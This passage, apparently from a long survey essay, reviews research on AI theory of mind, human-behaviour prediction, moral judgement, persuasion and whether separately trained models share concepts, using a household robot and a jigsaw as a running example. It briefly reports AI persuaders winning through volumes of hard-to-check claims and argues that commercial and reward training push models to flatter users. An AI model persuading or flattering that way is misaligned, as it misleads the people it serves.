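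The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. The simplest reacted to past moves, and the most sophisticated took account of how the player would respond to it. GPT-5 did better than human players against all of them. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. This is impressive, but people had only three seconds to choose each move, and GPT-5 was predicting programs, which reason more tidily than people do. The result is good evidence that a language model can reason about reasoning, but weaker evidence that it understands what people want, because in this game everybody wants to win.

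A household robot would also have to read gestures and glances. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that take images as well as text. Instructing them to reason about others to a particular depth didn't reliably change how they behaved in a coordination task. Most failed to give coherent nonverbal signals, and partners often failed to act on the signals they received.

### Ten million choices

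Unlike the stories about popcorn, most human behaviour has no correct answer, so a model that understands people has to predict their odd choices as well as their sensible ones. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. The training task was to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

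The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average penalty, calculated as in ordinary language-model training, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made, and Llama about 56%. In nearly every experiment, Centaur also did better than the specialised models that psychologists had built to explain the participants' behaviour. It kept an advantage when the researchers changed the cover story of a task or altered its structure.

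Critics have disputed whether Centaur makes these predictions for the right reasons. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose option J. A person would have followed the order, but Centaur still tended to give the answers that people had given in the original tasks. This suggests that it had learned patterns in people's choices and took little account of their goals. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat 256 digits from memory, whereas people manage about seven.

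The second objection defeats any claim that Centaur's mind works like a human one, but it is less serious for a claim about prediction. The first objection matters more here, because a system that predicts what people do without recognizing what they are trying to do will fail when their aims change, which is when knowing their goals is most useful.

Prediction also works much better for groups than for individuals. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments, which tested, for example, how much a particular message changed people's opinions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was no lower for experiments that had not been published when the model was trained. So GPT-4 had learned something fairly general about how Americans respond.

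Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to simulate individuals the same year. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave the model each transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person. Because people don't answer such surveys in quite the same way twice, the researchers compared the model's accuracy with how well participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The model was 85% as accurate as the participants. When it had only a person's demographic details, the figure was about 71%.

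A high accuracy score doesn't show that a model can predict how individuals differ. Suppose 90 out of 100 people would mind losing a half-finished jigsaw. A model that predicts "would mind" for everybody is right 90% of the time but can't identify any of the ten who wouldn't. A better test is whether the model's answers differ between people in the same way that the people's own answers do. In 2025, Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested this with simulations of a large panel of Americans who had each answered hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between individuals' answers and those of their simulations averaged only about 0.2, and the simulations' answers varied less than the people's did.

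General knowledge about people therefore gives the household robot a good prior, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the owner. A human guest is in the same position when she first arrives. The simulations are more disappointing because they already had a great deal of information about each person and gained less from it than one would hope.

### What people would object to

The robot also needs to know what its owner would think of an action. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples labelled with people's moral judgements. Some of the judgements are about whether an action was clearly wrong, and others are about whether an excuse for breaking an obligation is reasonable. One part of the collection contains pairs of situations, ranked by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. The researchers trained models to score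 the situations so that the more pleasant one in each pair scored higher.

Judging which of two situations is more pleasant is a small version of value specification, which Bostrom had considered hopeless to write by hand. The best model of 2020 agreed with people on about 80% of ordinary pairs and about two-thirds of a harder set. Nobody had to define pleasantness in terms of memory registers, because the model had already learned a great deal about it from text and needed only examples to identify it. The test was easier because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out dilemmas on which people disagreed. The people who wrote and labelled the examples were also all English speakers from a few Western countries.

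Later models seemed to do far better. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. But in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of similar scenarios by altering a few words. People's ratings shifted a lot, while the models' ratings, including Centaur's, shifted much less, as if the models were responding to the general topic. This is the same criticism Ullman made, applied to moral judgements instead of beliefs.

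In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found a different kind of discrepancy when they gave moral dilemmas to four leading models from the previous year and compared the answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. People tend to think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, and the models showed this bias more strongly. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so asking whether to do something could produce the opposite advice from asking whether to refrain from it. The researchers suspected that these tendencies came from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. If so, a model's answers can be misleading about what it has learned about people, as GPT-4's caution was in the story about the curtains.

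How closely a model matches "human judgement" also depends on which humans it is compared with. Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in dozens of countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and similar countries, and the resemblance declined with a country's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated dilemmas about whom a car should spare into more than 100 languages, put them to 19 models, and compared the answers with some 40 million human judgements from over 200 countries and territories. The models' agreement with people varied considerably between languages.

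These comparisons measure the answer a model gives when nobody tells it whose answer to give, so they partly test its defaults. A model may be able to predict that people in Seoul and Stockholm would disagree and still answer like an American. A fair test of its understanding would ask it to predict both groups' answers. Still, a robot that falls back on its default will often be wrong about an owner from elsewhere, and training text contains less by and about some cultures than others. Some questions also have no single right answer, as the disagreements over how to tidy cluttered desks showed.

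### Changing people's minds

Someone who is good at persuading people seems to understand them, so if machines are now better at it than people, that looks like indirect evidence that they understand people well. The largest comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations.

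In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

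| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

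The AI's advantage probably came from how much it wrote and how quickly, and had little to do with insight into the listener. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, and listeners could barely tell which claims were false.

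Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier experiments had found that this worked best. So the study does not show that the model would have worked out on its own what persuades people.

Still, the restricted AI did as well as debaters who had practised for hours and stood to win money, and it could hardly have done that without some grasp of what people find convincing. It made about twelve claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made about five, which suggests that persuasion depended on more than the number of claims for both. The debaters may have compensated for making fewer claims by using better judgement.

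Persuasion is a poor measure of knowing what somebody wants, because it changes what they want. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the robot talks its owner into putting the jigsaw away and she regrets it the next morning, it has predicted her reaction to an argument well without finding out whether she wanted the jigsaw on the table.

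### Patterns in text or a model of minds

Someone can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that language models understand people. The tests were built for humans, who have never read millions of stories about misplaced objects. A model may have learned only how such stories tend to continue. Ullman argues on these grounds that a test can be valid for people and still prove little about a machine, because we should judge a mind partly by how we think it reaches its answers.

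A language model might predict human goals from a collection of associations or by tracking who saw what, and the difference matters in unfamiliar cases. Associations will work on stories that resemble the ones they came from, while a system that tracks who saw what should also cope with an arrangement of rooms, people and objects that nobody has written about. A superintelligence would presumably create many such unfamiliar situations.

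*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends the approach researchers use with animals, which is to rule out simpler explanations one at a time and accumulate evidence. Kosinski's true-belief stories rule out the possibility that a model always repeats the label, but not every kind of learned association.

As a more demanding check, Ackerman made some scenarios in his game longer by adding irrelevant events, and others harder by adding changes in what somebody knew or believed. For example, a teammate's belief might become false and then true again. If the models were matching the surface of the text, the irrelevant events should also have reduced accuracy. In models answering without written reasoning, irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, while extra changes of belief reduced accuracy. We would expect this result if the models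 were tracking beliefs but had limited capacity to do so.

Children may learn theory of mind entirely from patterns in the language they hear. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how Sean Trott and colleagues tested this idea with a false-belief story. They used GPT-3 to measure how predictable each ending was from the wording alone. If that had fully explained people's answers, exposure to language could in principle have been enough. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and its probabilities explained only part of their behaviour. People may have relied on something besides patterns in language, but GPT-3 was also a weak model by current standards, and a better one might explain more of their behaviour.

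The most direct evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two small models as they processed false-belief stories. One probe could identify what the character believed, and another could identify what was true. The models therefore held the two separately, even though they conflicted. The probes also worked on kinds of stories they had not been trained on.

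A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to alter the network's internal activity and see whether its answers change. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity in the directions their probes had found, the models' performance on the stories changed substantially.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama stories in which two characters each put a drink into a container, sometimes without seeing what the other did. They copied pieces of the network's activity from one story to another to work out how it answered questions about what a character believed. As it read, the network labelled each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stored the matching labels together. When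 asked what a character believed, it looked up the combination that included that character's label. If the story said that one character could see the other, the network created another label for that fact and used it to retrieve what the second character had done and add it to what the first one believed.

This is a procedure for working out what somebody believes from what she could have observed. It doesn't depend on the particular drinks or names, so it is hard to describe as a memory of similar stories. But it is far from all that people do when they understand one another. The stories were a few sentences long and spelled out who could see whom. Beliefs about containers are convenient to study because the experimenter knows the right answer and can look for it in the network. The owner's feelings about her jigsaw would be much harder to study this way, because the experimenter would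 first have to know exactly what she wants.

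## Whether separately built minds form the same concepts, 2020 to 2026

The researchers who traced beliefs through a language model knew to look for the concepts of characters, containers and drinks. A superintelligence might use quite different concepts. It might predict people without any concept like "unfinished" or "wants", just as someone with unlimited computing power could predict a forest atom by atom. People would then find it very hard to learn what it knew about human goals, or to direct it towards them. If the clustering claim is right, a superintelligence is unlikely to think so differently, because minds that resemble ours should share many of our concepts. Since 2020, researchers have been testing whether separately built learners arrive at the same concepts.

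### What matters at a distance

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why we might expect separately built minds to share concepts. He imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. The model contains everything there is to know about trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". Real neural networks often do have such a part, perhaps a single neuron or a direction in their internal activity. Since this happens in networks with various designs and training data, Wentworth doubts that it depends on anything very special about them.

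His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes a tiny difference to the air around it, but random movements of other air molecules drown out that difference before it reaches a distant observer. The tree's height has effects that travel further. If X is the full state of the tree and Y is something far away, a summary S(X) is good enough when

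P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

A summary of X works for predicting Y if someone who knows the summary would predict Y no better by learning the rest of X. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that much the same summary works for many choices of Y, so learners that need to predict different things will still find the same concepts useful.

Similarly, the angle of each loose piece in the half-finished jigsaw has almost no effect on next week. But the fact that the jigsaw is half finished affects where the owner eats, what she does tomorrow evening, and how she reacts if it disappears. A robot with limited memory should therefore remember that the jigsaw is half finished and forget the angles.

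The argument depends on limited memory and computing power, since a mind that could simulate every molecule would not need summaries. Wentworth expects real systems to need summaries for the foreseeable future. A superintelligence would probably need them too, but its concepts could be much finer than ours.

### Why "tree" is an easier case than "what people value"

Wentworth argues that human values can be messy and still be a natural abstraction. Evolution assembled them from many rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but trees are also biologically messy, and the concept of a tree only has to summarise the mess. He concedes that a tree is an object while values are a property of humans, so he compares values to a property of trees, their branching pattern.

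In 2020 John Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He has since distinguished the things people care about from human values, and is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions but less sure that human values are.

One reason to doubt that separately built minds will form the same concepts is that a concept may depend on the history of the people who use it. An alien botanist could probably learn the concept "tree" by studying trees, but to learn "justice" it might also have to study human social instincts, which are complicated and depend on our evolutionary past.

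Goals pose another difficulty because a person affects distant things through her behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a summary could predict all of that behaviour without separating what she wants from the mistakes she makes. A language model can learn this distinction from what people write about one another, but then relevance at a distance explains less of how the model learned it.

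Wentworth also considers whether training could make a system act on its concept of human values. Developers would give the system imperfect data about what people want, and using the concept it already had might be the easiest way to fit the data. But if the data were too precise, the system could fit them better by modelling how they were collected, including what the developers' raters tended to approve of. The data would have to be good enough to indicate human values without revealing the raters' habits, and he warns that there may be no such middle range. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of success if the concept exists. Multiplying that by his 70% chance that it does exist gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He therefore thinks a machine will probably have the concept but probably won't be aligned with it by default.

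### Counting shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. The researchers treat photographs and sentences as shadows of the world, and think that networks trained on either will learn much the same model of it.

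A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the numbers in one have no fixed relationship to the numbers in the other, but they can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose representations in a vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for the captions, using a language model. If the two sets of ten have three items in common, that picture scores 0.3, and the overall score is the average across all the pictures. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

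Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which is sixteen times what chance would give but means that the two models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on more of 19 tasks formed a tight cluster, while weak models differed in many ways. The training data may explain part of this. Most of the 78 were fairly small networks trained on a wide variety of real and artificial image collections, and a network that has seen only artificial patterns is likely to be both weak and unusual.

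Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Every extra task rules out some representations that would not help with it. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple functions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

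PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of pictures, and both appear in 4%. If they appeared independently, both would appear in only 1%, so their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. In the idealised world, the words for red and orange have the same PMI as the colours in the pictures. Some common training methods make a network's measure of similarity match PMI, so networks trained on words and on pictures would end up with the same similarities. The researchers tested this by arranging real colours according to how they occur together in photographs. The result roughly matched the arrangement learned by language models, and both resembled how people perceive colour. A network can therefore learn from text alone roughly which colours look alike to us.

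In the real world, pictures and descriptions do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that a sentence can't fully describe a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". Many things people value are more like freedom of speech than the colour orange, so the evidence from colour may not extend to them.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained systems represent things similarly but rejects the appeal to Plato. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so it makes no sense for representations to converge on them. The objection is to the philosophical interpretation, so the measured agreement could still be real.

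### Correcting the scores

Some similarity measures give positive scores to networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. A network that uses more numbers to represent each input has more opportunities for accidental correlations. And researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match between the larger pair will tend to be higher even if all the matches are accidental. Both problems make larger networks look more alike, which is also what the hypothesis predicts.

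To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score each time. This showed how high a score could get by chance, and they counted only similarity above that level. They then re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly finds a link between performance and similarity only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

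That measure can overstate agreement, because with only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour when nothing better is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection to 15 million. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, so the vision and language models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The models can make different but equally sensible choices. Given a photograph of a car, for example, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

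Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall in agreement between vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, that agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the earlier studies mostly measured agreement on broad categories.

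Longer captions increased agreement up to a length of 100 to 250 words, but agreement then levelled off without closing the gap. When language models are ranked by benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, newer ones no longer follow the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, in which better models agreed more with vision models.

Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not show that two systems have the same concept. Two household robots might both group a half-finished jigsaw with a half-knitted scarf and an unfinished letter, one because they are unfinished and the other because somebody scolds it when it moves them. Their lists of neighbours would be identical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem and argues that measures based on correlation can't solve it. It suggests studying how a system uses a representation in tasks. An unfinished project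 whose owner never complains would help tell the two robots apart.

### Choosing the odd one out

Two networks can agree with each other without either resembling a person. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) tested for such a resemblance in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, using a psychology task in which a model picks the odd one out of three objects. Given a jigsaw, a chess set and a plate, most people would probably pick the plate.

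The researchers collected 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from a language model given the objects' names, and as many from a model given pictures. More than a billion combinations of three objects are possible, so they used the judgements to fit a description of each object that would predict the rest. Each description is a list of 66 numbers, which measure things such as how closely the object is associated with food or animals. Multiplying each of one object's numbers by the matching number for another object, then adding up the results, gives the similarity of the two. If a jigsaw scores 1 for "game" and 0 for "tableware", a chess set 0.9 and 0, and a plate 0 and 1, the jigsaw and the chess set have a similarity of 0.9. Both have a similarity of 0 to the plate, so the plate is the odd one out.

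Most of the dimensions made sense to people, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reported that the 66 dimensions also correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and that models that process both images and text matched people's choices better. The correlation with brain activity is partly to be expected, because some of these regions respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and any system that separates those categories well should match them to some extent.

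The advantage of models trained on images fits earlier findings. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's and models' ratings of 4,442 words. The ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, but less so on how words relate to the senses and bodily movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the researchers associated with its training on images. By contrast, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only on text develop a shared structure of concepts that predicts human judgements and brain activity. The two findings are compatible if text teaches most of a concept but leaves out some of what people learn through their bodies.

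### Robins, penguins and compression

Chen Shani and colleagues found a less human pattern in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, people considered a robin a very typical bird and a penguin a poor example.

Shani and colleagues sorted language models' vectors for the same words into groups by similarity. The groups matched the human categories much better than chance. But the vectors reproduced the typicality ratings poorly, so a model could group robins and penguins with other birds without capturing how much more birdlike people find the robin.

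They also measured how efficiently each way of grouping compresses information. A good compression uses few, tight groups and still loses little detail about the items in them. The models' groups were more efficient than the human categories. The researchers suggest that people accept some inefficiency in return for concepts that are flexible and rich in meaning. In their example, someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground remembers "big scary dog near kids", which drops the breed and colour but keeps what a parent would care about.

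That example suggests that what people want helps determine which details they keep. A system with other interests might compress the same scene differently, so there is good reason to doubt that every intelligent learner would share our concepts exactly. The measurements are weaker evidence. The main comparison used vectors for isolated words, but a language model adjusts its representation of a word to the surrounding text. The human categories came from psychologists' lists, which may not reflect how people group things in daily life. *From Tokens to Thoughts* acknowledges that its measures don't capture every aspect of how people form abstractions.

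These results and those of Koepke and colleagues suggest that separate learners agree more about broad categories than about the details within them. Whether broad agreement is enough depends on the situation. A robot needs only a broad category to recognise a jigsaw, but it needs a finer distinction to know whether the owner is still working on the jigsaw or has laid it out to check for missing pieces before giving it away.

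### A workspace inside Claude

Minds can also resemble each other in how they are organised. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that we aren't aware of. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and we can talk about it and reason with it deliberately.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something similar. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly.) The lens estimates how a pattern of activity inside the model affects the words it produces later, averaged over many contexts. This picks out concepts the model is ready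 to put into words, even if it never does. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, reports that these representations together have all five properties the researchers expect of a workspace.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, discuss the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They place the workspace in a band of the network's middle layers. They had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey before publication, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries. This is unusually good scrutiny, but not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explanation for other developers, reproduces a small example on an open model. It adds that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

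If nobody designed this workspace, its appearance is some evidence for the clustering claim, since any system that uses the same information for many purposes may benefit from keeping it where every process can reach it. But the lens detects what the model is ready to put into words, so it was bound to find representations that the model can report. Their other properties, such as their use in deliberate reasoning, are therefore better evidence. The workspace might also come from the training text alone. Claude learned from writing by people, who write mostly about what has entered their own workspace, and a network that learns to continue such writing might copy that organisation.

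Two minds could both have a workspace and use very different concepts in it. The lens may still be useful for studying whether a system understands human goals. If the household robot clears away the jigsaw, an engineer could check whether "she will be upset" had been active beforehand. If it had, that would be evidence that the robot had foreseen the objection. Its absence would be weaker evidence that the robot had not, because the robot might hold the prediction in a form it was not ready to put into words.

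### Different pressures

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point, or perhaps a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. He thinks current AI is fundamentally unlike animal minds. Yudkowsky described a similar space in 2006, but Karpathy relies less on the size of the space and more on what shaped the minds in it.

Animals had to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, so natural selection gave them fear, anger, and drives for status and reproduction. Social species also devoted a great deal of brainpower to friends and enemies. A language model starts by imitating human text, and Karpathy says reinforcement learning then gives it an urge to guess what the task is and how to collect the reward. In what he calls commercial evolution, companies also test versions of a model on many users and keep those that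 bring people back, so models tend to flatter.

Karpathy also argues that animals are under more pressure to be good at everything, because failing at almost any task can kill them. A language model can fail to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" without that consequence, so its abilities are more uneven. The strawberry example is now dated, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Karpathy gives no measurements, and his argument is more convincing about drives than about concepts. Dolphins and humans evolved under very different conditions, but both need some way of representing food and danger. The pressures he describes should make language models good at predicting people, since a model can't win the approval of millions of users without learning a lot about what they like. But what it learns may be biased towards what pleases them at the moment. If users rate a robot higher when it praises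 their jigsaws, training will teach it to praise jigsaws, even if they would have preferred an honest opinion.

He accepts that the contrast is muddled because language models are trained on so much human writing, which is why he has suggested thinking of them as ghosts or spirits.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI to have very uneven abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Success depends on the environment, since a server running a language model fails in a desert without electricity and a person fails in the deep sea. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they argue that we can't rank all minds on a single scale.

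They describe an intelligence as more familiar or more strange depending on how much it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They consider AI stranger than an octopus, because an octopus has a body and needs to find food and mates. This seems right about mechanisms and needs, but a language model is much more familiar in conversation because, unlike an octopus, it can discuss why someone would be upset about a lost jigsaw.

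Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers make these mistakes because they respond to real patterns that humans can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the view, common among critics, that the mistakes prove the classifier never understood the category. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a classifier mislabelled them, then gave each picture the mistaken label, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures could still recognise many ordinary photographs correctly, so the invisible patterns must have carried useful information about real cats and dogs.

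This experiment also affects how to interpret agreement between machines. An altered picture that fools one classifier will often fool others, which suggests that separately trained networks learn some of the same patterns that people can't see. Machines can therefore converge on features that people don't use. That would support the idea that learners discover regularities in the world, but it counts against those regularities always being human concepts.

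Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Ullman had argued that one revealing failure at theory of mind should count for more than many successes. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ullman wanted to know how a model reaches its answers, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel are asking how much a system can do. Strange mistakes still matter in practice. A robot could leave ten thousand half-finished jigsaws alone and then throw one away because of a pattern in the tablecloth. Its owners could not predict the next mistake, even though the robot would understand them very well on average.

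They also doubt that AI will exceed humans at virtually everything, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture. A difference in architecture alone doesn't imply this. A plane flies differently from a bird and can still outdo it in speed, height and range. If a system did become superhuman at nearly every task, including predicting people, its behavior would seem strange mostly because it had abilities we lack, though its internal workings might remain just as strange.

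### Shared data or shared intelligence

Most of the systems in these studies learned from material that humans made. Developers train language models on overlapping parts of the internet, so agreement among these models is not fully independent evidence that separately built minds form the same concepts. Koepke and colleagues say this overlap would lead us to expect the broad agreement they found between vision and language models. Even photographs are partly human data, because people choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the picture.

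Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Both could make AI systems resemble people or each other, even if many other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, since a system that only predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that drives a car.

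A better test would use a capable learner with no human data, and board games come close to providing one. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only from the rules and games against itself. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its internal activity, such as whether a player was threatening checkmate. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond what human players knew, and four grandmasters improved at related chess problems after studying examples. So AlphaZero formed many human concepts without human examples, but chess is a narrow domain, and AlphaZero had the same goal in it as human players. The rules of chess could not have taught it what people want outside the game.

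A superintelligence would still need data about people to understand human goals. If it had never encountered people or anything they had made, it would have no reason to form the concept of an unfinished jigsaw. With enough observations, it might well form a useful concept of what the jigsaw's owner wants, because her wants affect so much of what happens around her. How closely that concept matched ours could depend on whether it learned mainly from watching her or from reading what people say about one another.

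Reinforcement learning may gradually make AI systems less like us. A system that learns from reward has to notice only the distinctions that affect its reward, and it can use any concepts that help. Evidence about this is scarce. Huh and colleagues found that a vision model that had learned from captioned images agreed less with language models after further training to sort photographs into fixed categories. This shows that training for a narrower purpose can undo some of the agreement, although the training was not reinforcement learning. Koepke and colleagues checked whether later training explained why alignment with vision models had stopped increasing in newer language models. They got the same result when they left out models that had received later training, so that training doesn't seem to be the cause. But they did not compare the same model before and after a long period of reinforcement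 learning, which would be a more direct test.

The effect probably depends on the tasks. If developers reward a robot for keeping its owners satisfied over several months, it still needs to distinguish projects they have abandoned from ones they plan to finish, because confusing the two will reduce its reward. If they reward it only for how clear the table is at the end of the day, the distinction no longer helps. The robot might keep the concept from its earlier training, but the new training wouldn't reinforce it.

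## Whether knowing human goals leads a system to adopt them, 2023 to 2026

A robot can understand its owner's goals without serving them, for example if it keeps its concept of an unfinished project but stops acting on it. Since 2023, AI researchers have argued about how likely this is and whether the good behaviour of chatbots is a reason to think it less likely. The argument began with a dispute over what MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had predicted.

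### A function that anyone can question

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about and forecasts AI progress, published an essay on value misspecification. Some people had been saying that GPT-4's common sense refuted MIRI. MIRI's researchers had answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and had only doubted that it would care about them. Barnett accepted this answer, and wrote more than once that MIRI had never expected AIs to fail to understand human values.

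Barnett's own claim was about value specification, the problem of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes as people would. MIRI had said this would be hard. A system that merely understands people doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 comes much closer, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about these outcomes.

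Suppose a designer wants a household robot to prefer a table cleared of cups, with a half-finished jigsaw left untouched, over an empty table. In 2010 she would have had to define "unfinished" and "belongs to somebody" in code, but in 2023 she could have described both tables to GPT-4 and asked which the owner would like better.

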